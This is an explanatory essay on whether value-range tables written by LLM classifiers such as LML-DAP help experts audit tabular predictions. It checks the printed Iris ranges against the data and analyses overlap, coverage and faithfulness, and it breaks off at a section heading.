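# Do value ranges stated per class by LLM classifiers help people audit predictions?

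## What must an expert know about a classifier to audit its predictions?

A classifier is a program that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes. A bank may use one to sort loan applicants by whether they are likely to repay or default, and a botanist may use one to sort flowers by species. The cases usually come as tabular data, in which each row is a case and each column is a feature, a recorded property such as income or petal length. When a case's class is already known, an additional column holds the class label. Liang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *TLRD*, list credit scoring, healthcare and supply-chain planning among the industrial uses of such tables, and note that ensembles of decision trees still dominate there.

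The widely used Iris dataset contains 150 flowers, 50 from each of three species (setosa, versicolor and virginica). For each flower, it gives the length and width in centimetres of the sepals (the leaf-like parts that enclose the bud) and of the petals. With these four measurements as coordinates, every possible flower is a point in a four-dimensional space. A classifier divides this space into regions, and its decision boundary is the set of points where the prediction changes from one class to another. With two features, a person can see the boundary on a plot. Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024), in *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, query the model at each point of a grid and colour the plane by its answers. With four or more features, the full boundary can't be plotted this way, so anyone who wants to know where it runs needs a summary.

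Some recent classifiers are large language models (LLMs), programs trained on huge collections of text to predict the next word or word fragment. To use one on a table, a developer first writes each row as text. *Language Model Representations for Efficient Few-Shot Tabular Classification* (2026) uses the pattern "Feature A: 1.2, Feature B: 3.4". The developer then puts labelled rows into the prompt, adds the new case, and takes the class name that the model produces next as the prediction. The labelled rows serve as training data, but the model's parameters don't change. Researchers call this in-context learning.

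An auditor can print and read the branches of a decision tree, but an LLM has billions of parameters, too many to read. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (Garnelo and Czarnecki, 2026) warns that with a dataset as famous as Iris, the LLM may also draw on labels from its pre-training data. The prompt may therefore not contain everything the prediction depends on.

### A table of ranges

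One response is to have the LLM summarise the data first, and then to classify new cases with that summary in the prompt. Vadlapati (2024), in *LML-DAP*, describes the best-documented system of this kind. Its summary is a range table: one row per class, with an interval and an estimated average for each numeric feature. For Iris, the LLM Llama 3.1 (70B) produced these ranges, in centimetres, with the averages in brackets:

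| Class | Sepal length | Sepal width | Petal length | Petal width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setosa | 4.3–5.8 (5.01) | 2.3–4.4 (3.4) | 1.0–1.9 (1.51) | 0.1–0.6 (0.24) |
| Versicolor | 4.9–6.7 (5.94) | 2.0–3.6 (2.77) | 3.0–4.9 (4.25) | 1.0–1.8 (1.32) |
| Virginica | 4.9–7.9 (6.59) | 2.2–3.8 (3.06) | 4.5–6.9 (5.55) | 1.4–2.5 (2.03) |

The most literal way to read such a table is as a box rule, where a case fits a class if every feature lies within that class's range. A flower with sepals of 5.0 by 3.4 cm and petals of 1.4 by 0.2 cm fits only setosa. But a flower with sepals of 6.0 by 2.8 cm and petals of 4.7 by 1.6 cm fits both versicolor and virginica. The LLM also fills in a comments column, where it can add an overlap warning that cases may be confused because the ranges of two classes overlap. Vadlapati omits this column from the printed table for lack of space.

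In the paper, the overlap warning is mainly meant to alert the model itself to a possible misclassification. Vadlapati mentions the benefit to people in one sentence, claiming that interpretability "allows human experts to understand the decision process of the model". This is a hypothesis, since Vadlapati reports no study with experts and no test of whether the predictions follow the ranges. It is also vague, because an expert might want to use such an understanding for several purposes.

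### Four audit tasks

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose valuing an explanation by how much it improves a specified decision. To specify the decision, a researcher must state which actions the person can take, which fact the person does not know when acting, and how much each action is worth for each possible state of that fact. For a classifier of tabular data, at least four tasks are worth specifying separately.

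The auditor may want to predict what the model will do. The usual test is forward simulation, in which a person sees a new case and an explanation, but not the output, and names the class that the model will give. The explanation must therefore imply a class for every case, including flowers that fit two rows of the table or none, and cover anything else that affects the prediction. The auditor passes by naming the model's output, even if the model gets the species wrong. In a harder version, the person predicts how the output would change with the input, for instance how much wider the petals must be before the prediction changes from versicolor to virginica.

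Spotting a wrong prediction takes different knowledge from forward simulation. The auditor sees the output and must accept or reject it. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means accepting correct predictions and rejecting wrong ones. In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) let f(x) be the true class of case x and g(x) the model's prediction. Forward simulation concerns only g. Error-spotting concerns z(x), which is 1 where f(x) ≠ g(x) and 0 elsewhere, and nobody can work out z from g without knowing something about f. Chen, Feng and colleagues conclude that an explanation derived from the model may improve a person's grasp of g, but cannot improve their grasp of f or z unless they bring intuitions about the task, such as a botanist's sense of what virginica looks like. Guo and colleagues prove that if an ideal reasoner already knows how features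 and outcomes are related, an explanation computed from a case and its prediction adds nothing to what the reasoner can get from the case and prediction alone. If explanations help people, it is because people do not extract everything from the data unaided.

An auditor looking for a systematic fault cares more about patterns than about any one flower. For example, the model might label every versicolor with petals longer than 4.5 cm as virginica, or a lender's model might mark down everyone who has recently moved house. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) describes the established method, in which researchers feed an algorithm new inputs and review its outputs for bias and other unwanted behaviour, without needing to know its design. This is slow, and a good explanation could speed it up by suggesting where to look. In *Rigorous Interpretation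 Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) hope that interpretability will also lead to the root causes of bad behaviour and let people predict problems before they arise. For either purpose, the explanation has to hold over a whole region of cases. It also has to name the features the model really uses, or a developer may try to fix the wrong one.

Finally, someone may have to justify or contest a single decision. In US lending, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9*, its official commentary on notices of refused credit, requires that the stated reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the age of the applicant's car counted against the application, the lender must give that as the reason, even though its relation to creditworthiness may not be clear to the applicant. The lender need not explain how or why the factor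 counted.

European law requires more on that last point. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU), concerns an Austrian customer whom a mobile operator refused a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer must be able to understand which personal data the procedure used and how, well enough to challenge the result. It suggested that the company could explain how far different data would have changed the result, and added that disclosing an algorithm alone would not be enough. A table of the ranges found among past borrowers shows neither how the procedure used the applicant's data nor how far different data would have changed the result, unless the classifier applied those ranges to the applicant.

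### One range, three readings

One cell of the Iris table gives versicolor's petal length as 3.0–4.9 cm. This range can describe the training data, the model or the species, and each interpretation requires a different check.

If the cell describes the training data, it means that the shortest versicolor petal among the 50 rows measures 3.0 cm and the longest 4.9 cm. Anyone with the file can check this by sorting a column. If the cell describes the model, it means that the classifier answers versicolor when petal length is in that range and the other features fit, and gives a different answer outside it. An auditor can check this only by giving the model flowers to classify and recording its answers. If the cell describes the species, it means that versicolor petals in nature range from 3.0 to 4.9 cm. A sample of 50 flowers can't establish this, because another flower may have a longer petal.

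An LLM may copy each class's minimum and maximum correctly from the data but then classify by resemblance to the example rows in its prompt. Its table of ranges then describes the data accurately but not how the model classifies. The LLM may also write down a mistaken range and apply it strictly, in which case the table misdescribes the data but accurately describes how the model classifies. A lender's table could be accurate about both the data and the model but still misdescribe current applicants because the data came from a boom year.

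Which reading matters depends on the task. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues this for a different sort of explanation, scores that divide the credit for a prediction among the features. A refused loan applicant who wants to know what to change needs scores that are true to the bank's model, because changing a feature the model ignores won't affect the decision. A biologist looking for genes that influence the response to a cancer drug has little interest in one particular model, so it is better to spread the credit over all the correlated genes that carry information, including those the model left out.

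A range table could describe the model wrongly and still help an auditor catch errors. Forward simulation and contesting a decision require the second reading, in which the ranges describe the model, but the first and third may be more useful for catching errors. The negative result of Chen, Feng and colleagues applies to explanations derived from the model. A correct summary of labelled data is not derived from the model, and it carries information about f that the auditor may lack. For example, if the model answers setosa for a flower with 4.7 cm petals, the table gives the auditor good grounds to object, even if the model never used it.

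Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that a reliable model and a correct explanation of that model do not together justify a claim about how the predicted phenomenon works, however good each becomes. Researchers test reliability by comparing the model's outputs with outcomes, and they test the explanation by comparing it with the model, so neither test examines the mechanism behind the outcomes. The argument concerns causes and mechanisms, so an expert may still conclude that the classes lie roughly where the model puts them in the region where someone has tested it. But an expert who reads "petal length separates these species" off a table as a finding about plant biology needs evidence from elsewhere.

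### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what actually determines the model's predictions, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a reader. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on keeping the two apart. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome there, because it convinces the judge without showing what determined the prediction. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be convincing whether or not the prediction is right.

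Even useful explanations can be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text to explain its prediction. It highlights random content words when the prediction is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust outputs with highlighted commas and would make better decisions, even though the highlights don't reflect how the model works. Better decisions by users therefore don't establish that an explanation is faithful. Experts' opinions of the explanation don't either, because an expert who could judge its faithfulness by eye would already understand the model.

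Range tables make it unusually easy to mistake a plausible explanation for a faithful one. A botanist will find the Iris table convincing because it resembles what botanists know about irises, but it would resemble that just as closely if the LLM ignored the table when classifying. The LLM also writes a short reason for each prediction, and according to *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024), the way developers train LLMs favours plausibility over faithfulness in such self-explanations.

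Nobody can directly observe how an LLM makes decisions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) therefore describes every test of faithfulness as a proxy with its own assumptions, and calls validation an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation might be faithful enough for some inputs, such as small-petalled flowers, but unreliable for others.

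### Readable models and added explanations

Using a model that people can read avoids much of this difficulty. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) distinguishes transparency, which concerns how the model works, from post-hoc explanation, which gives further information about a model that may stay opaque. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (2026) calls a model interpretable by design if the prediction itself is "computed through an inspectable structure". The strictest form is simulatability, which *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) defines as a person's ability to inspect the whole model at once and calculate its output for a given input. A decision tree with three questions meets this definition, but one with three thousand is too large to inspect at once, even though every branch is legible.

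In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues against added explanations. An explanation that matched the original model perfectly could replace it, but in practice explanations deviate somewhere. If an explanation agrees with the model on 90% of cases, a reader cannot tell whether a given case is among the other 10%. An explanation can also match the model's outputs while misstating what the model computes. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race. An explanation that refers only to race might reproduce most of the predictions, even though the model does not use race. Rudin prefers to call such explanations summaries of predictions.

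Jacovi and Goldberg object that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone has checked it. The check is easy for a short tree or a rule that ordinary code applies, because the auditor reads the same text that the computer runs. Readability still does not guarantee that readers get what they need, as *GFGE* (2026) cautions and the European court's remark about bare algorithms illustrates.

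The range table in LML-DAP fits neither category well. The LLM writes the table before making any predictions, so it is not an explanation added afterwards, and it is included in the prompt, so it can influence the answer. But the prediction does not have to depend on it. The prompt also contains rows retrieved from the dataset, with an instruction to give the table and the rows equal priority. For the flower with petals of 4.7 by 1.6 cm, the box rule returns two classes but the LLM has to return one, so something other than the ranges must decide between them. Perhaps it is the averages, the retrieved rows or what the model learned about irises in pre-training, but an auditor cannot tell which from the table.

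## How does an LLM build a table of value ranges and classify with it?

LML-DAP has two stages. The LLM writes the range table in the first, Language Model Learning (LML), and classifies new cases in the second, Data-Augmented Prediction (DAP). The method was meant to spare data scientists the work of cleaning data and engineering features. The first version of the paper, *LML* (Vadlapati, 2024), prints all four prompts, which show what the LLM receives and must produce at each step. Vadlapati revised the paper twice in autumn 2024 and published it in an engineering journal in 2025.

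### From rows to ranges

A program first splits the training data into chunks of at most 15,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that an LLM reads. All four models in the experiment accept at least 128,000 tokens at once, but smaller chunks are faster to process and avoid providers' rate limits. The Iris dataset fits into one chunk. The Mushroom dataset, with 8,124 rows and 22 features, fills about a dozen even if each value takes only one token.

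The LLM receives each chunk as comma-separated text and must return a range table for it. For a categorical feature, the LLM lists the categories instead of an interval. It also counts the rows of each class and writes a comment.

In the prompt, Vadlapati asks for "exact patterns that separate each label from the rest". A range shows where a class's values lie, but it separates two classes only if their ranges don't overlap. With only one row per class, the table also can't represent some patterns. For example, if both very low and very high readings of a hormone indicate a disease, the range for patients has to run from the lowest reading to the highest, which includes every healthy person in the middle.

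The prompt includes the instruction "Don't write code", so the LLM has to find the ranges by reading. Because it generates the numbers as text, it can make mistakes that a spreadsheet wouldn't, such as giving the wrong length for the shortest of 50 petals. The printed Iris ranges do contain errors.

Another instruction makes the ranges harder to interpret. It tells the LLM to treat any small part of the data that looks unusual or suspicious as noise or data poisoning (rows that someone has corrupted on purpose), to mention it, and to leave it out of the table. The LLM might therefore exclude a genuine versicolor with unusually long petals from its class's range. When the stated maximum is lower than the largest value in the file, an auditor can't tell whether the LLM misread the column or dropped a row, unless a comment mentions the exclusion.

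If the data fill several chunks, the LLM then merges the chunk tables. The correct range for the whole dataset runs from the smallest minimum to the largest maximum. The correct average weights each chunk's average by its number of rows. If 40 petals average 4.2 cm and another 10 average 4.7 cm, all 50 average 4.3 cm, not the 4.45 cm that an unweighted mean would give. The chunk tables include row counts for this, but the LLM again does the arithmetic without code. Merging can also preserve earlier mistakes. If the LLM writes 0.3 instead of 3.0 as the minimum for one chunk, even a correct merge keeps the 0.3.

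### Where the overlap warnings come from

Vadlapati wants overlap warnings to alert the model, but neither of the two summarising prompts mentions overlap. Both contain instructions to comment on the patterns and anything unusual, so the LLM may or may not add a warning.

The first version of the paper still includes the LLM's comments on the Iris classes. The LLM described setosa's patterns as consistently distinct and wrote that versicolor "may be misclassified as a consequence of overlapping bounds with other labels". For virginica, it noted the large petals and added that rule-based models might be possible.

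The versicolor warning is justified, but it leaves out the other class and the features involved. In the printed table, petals 4.5–4.9 cm long and 1.4–1.8 cm wide fit both versicolor and virginica. The virginica row needs a warning too, because an auditor who reads only that row would think simple rules could settle such cases. Code could list every overlap from the ranges alone, because two ranges overlap whenever the larger minimum is no greater than the smaller maximum.

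### From ranges to a prediction

For each new case, the LLM first uses the column types, the range table and the case itself to write a query, a short filter that the Python library pandas runs on the dataset. The example query in the prompt keeps rows with a petal length above 1.0 and a petal width below 1.0. A query may have at most 350 characters and should return only a few similar rows. If it returns nothing, the LLM is shown the failed query and tries again. The retrieved rows may take up to 30,000 tokens, enough for the whole Iris dataset.

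The LLM's query can determine the classification before the prediction step begins. In the printed ranges, only setosa has petals narrower than 1.0 cm, so the example filter returns only setosas. If the LLM writes that filter for a new flower, every row it gets back is labeled setosa. The choice of filter matters more for an ambiguous flower, such as one with petals of 4.7 by 1.6 cm. A filter for petals longer than 4.5 cm returns mostly virginicas, while a filter for lengths from 4.0 to 4.8 cm returns mostly versicolors. Both filters include the new flower's length, and the range table doesn't determine which one the LLM will write. An auditor would therefore need the query log as well as the table.

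The LLM then receives the retrieved rows, the range table and the new case, and must give a class and a reason. Only the instruction to give the rows and the table equal priority balances them. No formula sets their weights, so the influence of each may vary from case to case.

The LLM must also write its prediction before its reason. LLMs generate text from left to right, so the written reason can't have influenced the prediction. The reason may still be correct, but the procedure does nothing to ensure that it is.

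The sample answer in the prompt is a poor example. It predicts setosa on the grounds that all rows have a sepal length below 1.0, although the shortest sepal in Iris is 4.3 cm. The statement would be true of setosa's petal width, so this may be a slip. The sample is fixed text in the printed template, so prompts about wine or mushrooms would contain it too. It also refers to the retrieved rows, not the range table. If an LLM follows the sample, its reasons won't help an auditor tell whether the ranges affected the prediction.

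### What the accuracy scores measure

Vadlapati tested four models from 2024 on six public datasets, with these results:

| Dataset | Features | Test rows | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 (70B) | Llama 3.1 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4 | 30 | 97% | 80% | 100% | 60% |
| Wine | 13 | 30 | 93% | 83% | 90% | 40% |
| Zoo | 16 | 23 | 87% | 83% | 83% | 39% |
| Raisin | 7 | 20 | 85% | 95% | 80% | 65% |
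| Rice | 8 | 20 | 65% | 100% | 70% | 70% |
| Mushroom | 22 | 20 | 100% | 70% | 70% | 35% |

These scores are mainly of historical interest, since much stronger LLMs have replaced all four models. The three larger models average between 82% and 88% across the datasets, and the smallest averages 52%. On Mushroom, which has two classes with ten test rows each, the smallest model scored below the 50% expected from random guessing. Vadlapati counts 90% or more as excellent and concludes that the system could outperform conventional machine-learning models.

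The experiment doesn't compare LML-DAP with a conventional model, but another paper reports results from one on two of the same datasets. In *Language models are weak learners*, Manikandan, Jiang and Kolter (2023) trained XGBoost, a widely used ensemble of decision trees, on half of the rows and tested it on rows it had not seen. XGBoost classified about 95% of the irises and 96% of the wines correctly. LML-DAP's best scores, 100% and 93%, are not clearly better, and they come from an easier test.

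The test is easier because Vadlapati made each test row by averaging two training rows of the same class and left both in the training data. The query can therefore retrieve the two flowers that were averaged, along with their labels. Vadlapati kept these rows so that the model would have enough data to learn from, and argues that averaging adds enough variation to test generalisation.

But the average of two numbers lies between them, so if two versicolor petals fall within the class's true range, their average does too. The same holds for every numeric feature, so no test row can fall outside the true ranges of its own class. The experiment therefore can't show what the system does with an unusually large versicolor or with a flower that fits no row of the table. It can still test cases that fit two classes, but averaging makes these rarer. The average of two independently chosen flowers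 has a standard deviation √2 times smaller than that of a single flower, so test rows cluster near the middle of their class. If two classes follow bell curves of equal width and a cut-off halfway between them misclassifies 10% of individual flowers, it misclassifies only about 3.5% of averaged pairs. For Mushroom, it is unclear what the test rows are, since its features are categories such as odour and cap colour, which have no average.

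The samples are also small. If a model gets 20 out of 20 right, the exact 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 83% to 100%. For 14 out of 20, it runs from about 46% to 88%. These intervals account only for chance in which test rows were chosen. Vadlapati notes that repeating a test may give slightly different results, and the table shows only one score per test.

Some models may also have known the answers. Garnelo and Czarnecki tested for this by removing every row of one class from the training data and then asking for predictions on the removed rows. A method that learns only from the data it receives can't name a class it has never seen, so it must score zero, as all eight conventional methods did. Claude Opus 4.6 recovered the removed Iris labels almost perfectly and a large share of the Wine labels. The four models in the LML-DAP experiment are much older and may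 have memorised less. Averaged flowers also appear in no textbook, so a model can't simply recall their labels. But a model that remembers which measurements go with which species can classify them without the range table.

No independent test of LML-DAP appears to have been published. In the closest later design, by Liang and colleagues, ordinary code computes the minimum, maximum, mean, standard deviation and quartiles of each numeric feature in each class. It also picks 16 labelled rows similar to the new case, divided among the classes. An LLM then classifies the new case using the statistics and these rows. On Adult, an income-prediction dataset, this raised the F1 score of GPT-OSS-120B from 58.2 to 66.6, compared with 72.0 for XGBoost. (F1 balances missed cases against false alarms, and 100 is perfect.) On records of diabetes patients, the LLM's score rose from 21.1 to 37.3, compared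 with 42.7 for XGBoost. Correct class statistics and similar rows together seem to help an LLM, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the ranges.

Liang and colleagues use this setup mainly to train smaller LLMs. A teacher LLM receives the statistics, the similar rows and the true label, and writes an explanation of why the label is plausible. They train the smaller LLM to produce the label and such an explanation from the new case alone. Its explanations still compare the case with the ranges, although its prompt no longer includes them.

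### Other classifiers that read a summary

In LML-DAP, the prediction depends on retrieved rows as well as the table. *Verbalized Machine Learning* (Xiao, Bamler and colleagues, 2024) uses no retrieved rows. It writes the classifier as f(x; θ), where x is the new case and θ is a text that describes the task and the learned rule. One LLM acts as f and applies the text to x. A second LLM receives ten training cases at a time, with the predictions and the correct answers, and rewrites θ to reduce the errors.

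In one experiment, the training data formed two clusters on a plane. After the first batch, the second LLM wrote that points with x above 0 belong to class 2 and the others to class 1. This rule was perfect, but the LLM kept revising it and ended with a very deep decision tree. For two concentric circles, Xiao and colleagues supplied the hint that the boundary was a circle, and the LLM's text then gave its centre and radius. In runs without a hint, accuracy on the 20 test points was 100% for the clusters and 95% for the circles, the same as when they just put examples in the prompt.

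Xiao and colleagues call such models fully interpretable because people can read the learned text, but an LLM still has to apply that text. They report that numerical errors remain even when the LLM has understood the right formula. An LLM could likewise apply a correct range from a table and still misjudge whether a value lies inside it. Most of their experiments use two-dimensional data and fewer than 200 training points, and they found that LLMs handle high-dimensional data poorly in this setup. Garnelo and Czarnecki later saw a similar decline when they put whole datasets into the prompt. By about 16 features, Claude Opus 4.6 did no better on most datasets than always guessing the most common class.

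One way to reduce numerical errors is to replace numbers with words. In Summary Boosting (SummaryBoost), Manikandan and colleagues sort each numeric feature into a few bins named, for example, "low", "medium" and "high". An LLM turns every row into a short description, and then summarises a sample of these descriptions. To classify a new case, the LLM reads the summary and the description of the case and completes a sentence such as "This flower will be classified as". Named bins worked best of the several ways the team tried to represent numbers. Vadlapati presents numeric ranges as an advance on this binning but does not compare the two.

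No single summary makes the final decision in SummaryBoost. The method produces a series of them, and after each round it gives more weight to the training rows that the latest summary got wrong, so that the next sample contains more of them. The final prediction is a weighted vote. With K classes and a weighted error rate ε, a summary's vote counts

α = ln((1 − ε)/ε) + ln(K − 1).

With three classes, random guessing is wrong two-thirds of the time and gets a weight of zero. A summary wrong on 20% of cases counts three times as much as one wrong on 50%. An auditor would have to read all the summaries, combine them with these weights, and still guess how the LLM interprets each one.

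The results on numeric data were weak. With a version of GPT-3, a single summary misclassified 27.5% of irises and the full vote 19.3%, compared with 5.4% for XGBoost. SummaryBoost did better on some very small datasets, including one with 73 rows where its error rate was 20.7%, half that of XGBoost. Manikandan and colleagues attribute this to the LLM's general knowledge, and performance fell when they replaced the feature names with neutral labels. *From Prompts to Trees* (2026) reports the same effect without any summary or examples, with accuracy dropping substantially when the feature names and task description were removed from the prompt. LML-DAP keeps the column names in its prompts, so the same range of numbers might lead to different predictions under a different column name.

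Other designs combine a summary with examples, as LML-DAP does. *Summarize-Exemplify-Reflect* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes one called InsightTab. XGBoost first sorts the training rows into groups of similar cases. GPT-4 Turbo writes rules for each group and merges them into one list. A smaller LLM then tries to classify the cases that are hardest for XGBoost, and GPT-4 Turbo adds rules to cover the smaller LLM's mistakes. The smaller LLM classifies new cases using the rules and a set of easy examples.

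One of its rules for predicting income is that people with a bachelor's degree or higher generally earn more than $50,000 a year. Another associates agricultural work and little education with lower incomes. For a farmer with a degree, the rules don't determine an answer, so the LLM has to weigh them. A range table is more precise than these rules because anyone can check whether a number lies within a range.

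With 16 to 128 training rows, InsightTab reached an average F1 score of 64.8 over nine datasets, compared with 52.5 for XGBoost, though Yuan and colleagues found XGBoost more effective when training data is plentiful. When they removed the examples from InsightTab, the average fell from 64.1 to 28.0 with Mistral 7B as the smaller LLM, and from 62.6 to 40.0 with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The written rules alone were therefore far from enough for these LLMs to classify well, although part of the drop may have come from the models repeating the same answer, which can make F1 very low. Nobody has tested LML-DAP in this way by removing its retrieved rows, but the InsightTab result is a reason to doubt that LML-DAP's range table accounts for most of its performance.

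In ProtoLLM, an LLM describes each class and a formula makes the final prediction. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Empowered Prototype Learning for Zero and Few-Shot Tasks on Tabular Data*, ask an LLM for typical values of each feature in each class, one feature at a time, without showing it any data. They repeat each question ten times and average the answers. The LLM also rates how important each feature is. The typical values, weighted by importance, form a prototype for each class. If a few labelled rows are available, the method averages them in. The formula then calculates the distance between the new case and every prototype, and the nearest class gets the highest probability.

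The averages in the Iris table could serve as prototypes of this kind. The flower with sepals of 6.0 by 2.8 cm and petals of 4.7 by 1.6 cm fits the ranges of both versicolor and virginica. Without importance weights, its distance is 0.53 from the versicolor averages and 1.15 from the virginica averages, so the formula classifies it as versicolor. Anyone with a calculator can repeat this and work out how much larger the petals would have to be to change the answer.

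The prototypes can still be wrong. Wang and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 50% is chance level. Without any labelled rows, ProtoLLM averaged 76% over nine datasets. Two of these were released too late to be in the LLM's training data. ProtoLLM scored 97% on the one about predicting people's age group from health data. It scored only 59% on the one about soybean varieties, because the LLM's prototypes were of little use there, even though the formula applied them exactly.

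## Are the stated ranges correct, and how much can ranges alone decide?

Anyone can check the printed Iris table, because the measurements of all 150 flowers are public. The table has 12 ranges and therefore 24 bounds, of which 21 are correct. All three errors are upper bounds for versicolor:

| Versicolor | Printed range (cm) | True range (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Sepal length | 4.9–6.7 | 4.9–7.0 |
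| Sepal width | 2.0–3.6 | 2.0–3.4 |
| Petal length | 3.0–4.9 | 3.0–5.1 |

Two of the averages are also noticeably off. Setosa petals average 1.46 cm in length, but Vadlapati's table has 1.51. Virginica sepals average 2.97 cm in width, but the table has 3.06. (The widely used copy of Iris in the UCI repository differs from the original in two setosa rows, which affects none of the ranges.)

The prompt's instruction to ignore unusual data might explain the two upper bounds that are too low. Three versicolors have sepals longer than 6.7 cm (6.8, 6.9 and 7.0), and two have petals longer than 4.9 cm (5.0 and 5.1). These flowers are hardly outliers, though, since there is no gap between their measurements and the rest. The instruction can't explain the sepal width error, because no versicolor sepal is wider than 3.4 cm and leaving out rows can't raise the maximum to 3.6.

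This is one table from one run of a 2024 model, so it is weak evidence of how often current LLMs make such mistakes. Iris is also an easy case, because the whole dataset fits into one chunk and its summary statistics appear in many tutorials. Nobody seems to have published a similar check on larger or less familiar data. But an auditor who has the training file can compute the true ranges with a few lines of code and compare them with the LLM's.

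### The box rule

How much the errors matter depends on which flowers they affect. Applying the table literally makes it possible to count them.

Suppose a table has p numeric features. For class k, let aₖⱼ be the lower bound of feature j and bₖⱼ the upper bound. The p intervals together form a box in the space of all possible cases:

Bₖ = [aₖ₁, bₖ₁] × [aₖ₂, bₖ₂] × … × [aₖₚ, bₖₚ]

A case x fits class k if aₖⱼ ≤ xⱼ ≤ bₖⱼ for every feature j. It may fit one class, several or none, and the box rule determines its class only if it fits exactly one.

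The boxes of classes k and m overlap only if their intervals overlap on every feature. In symbols, this must hold for each j:

max(aₖⱼ, aₘⱼ) ≤ min(bₖⱼ, bₘⱼ)

If two classes' ranges don't overlap on even one feature, no example can fit both classes. For instance, 23 of the 50 versicolors fit setosa's ranges for both sepal length and sepal width. But setosa petals are at most 1.9 cm long and versicolor petals are at least 3.0 cm, so no flower fits both classes. A warning that the two species overlap in sepal length would be true, but it would warn readers about a confusion that petal length rules out.

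Versicolor and virginica do overlap on all four features. With the true ranges, the shared region covers sepals of 4.9–7.0 by 2.2–3.4 cm and petals of 4.5–5.1 by 1.4–1.8 cm. The box rule sorts the 150 flowers as follows:

| Ranges | Fits only the right class | Fits only the wrong class | Fits both versicolor and virginica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed table | 127 | 5 | 18 |
| True minimum and maximum | 124 | 0 | 26 |

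Every training flower fits the true ranges of its own class, because those ranges are defined by all the flowers in the class. The printed ranges exclude five versicolors (rows 51, 53, 77, 78 and 84 in the usual order), whose sepals or petals are longer than the printed versicolor maximum. These five fit only the printed virginica ranges, so an auditor using the printed table would take them for clear virginicas, although the true ranges leave all five undecided.

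The same errors correctly rule out versicolor for three virginicas, whose petals are too long for the shortened range, so the printed table gets more flowers right than the true one. The printed table also understates the overlap, giving 18 ambiguous flowers instead of 26, which makes the species look easier to separate than they are. The sepal width error affects none of the 150 flowers.

Even with correct ranges, the box rule gives no answer for 26 flowers, about one in six. Ranges are an inefficient way to use these measurements, since a decision tree with only two cut-offs classifies 144 of the same flowers correctly.

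### New cases and outliers

An auditor usually cares about cases that aren't in the training data, and some of these will fall outside the range of their own class. For one feature, the expected share inside has a simple formula. The n training values divide the number line into n + 1 gaps, counting the two open-ended ones beyond the minimum and maximum. A new value from the same source is equally likely to land in any of them, so the chance that it falls within the range is

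(n − 1)/(n + 1).

R Documentation's *Nonparametric Tolerance Interval for a Continuous Distribution* derives this from a 1941 result by the statistician Samuel Wilks. It holds for any continuous distribution if the draws are independent.

With 50 flowers per species, the expected coverage of a single feature's range is 49/51, or 96%. To fit its own box, a new flower has to be within range on all four features. If the features were independent, the chance would be (49/51)⁴, or about 85%. Flowers that are large on one feature tend to be large on others, which can raise the figure. Whatever the correlations, the box's expected coverage is between 84% and 96%. Each feature excludes 2/51 of new flowers on average, so the four together exclude between 2/51, if the exclusions overlap completely, and 8/51, if they don't overlap at all.

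One check on real data is to compute the ranges from 149 of the 150 flowers, apply the box rule to the flower left out, and repeat this for every flower. The left-out flower fits its own class in 132 cases, or 88%. Of these, 112 fit only the right class and 20 fit both versicolor and virginica. Of the other 18 flowers, 12 fit no class and six fit only the wrong one. The table therefore gives a single correct answer for about 75% of new flowers, compared with 83% of the flowers used to build it.

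More features make the problem worse. The Wine dataset has 13, and if each class had 50 rows and the features were independent, only 59% of new wines would fall within all 13 ranges for their own class. Additional features can separate classes that would otherwise overlap, but each also gives a new case another range to fall outside. Someone who reads the ranges one at a time may not notice this, since each covers 96% of its class.

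The minimum and maximum are also sensitive to data errors. If someone types one versicolor's petal length as 41 cm instead of 4.1, versicolor's upper bound rises from 5.1 to 41. The number of virginicas that also fit versicolor's ranges then rises from eight to 13.

A common remedy is to use percentiles. A range from the 5th to the 95th percentile leaves out the most extreme tenth of the values, so a single typing error barely moves it. But it also deliberately excludes some genuine members of the class. A simple version for Iris runs from the third-smallest value to the third-largest, which has an expected coverage of 45/51, or 88%, on each feature. These trimmed ranges nearly eliminate the overlap, leaving only one flower that fits two classes. But 24 flowers now fit no class, four versicolors fit only virginica, and the number that fit only the right class falls from 124 to 121.

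Trimming therefore mostly replaces one kind of undecided case with another. Min–max ranges are better for showing what values a class can take, and trimmed ranges are better for showing which values are typical, so the choice depends on the audit. The table has to specify which kind it gives. LML-DAP prompts the LLM for "min-max" ranges but also instructs it to ignore unusual rows, so its ranges could be either.

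### What ranges leave out

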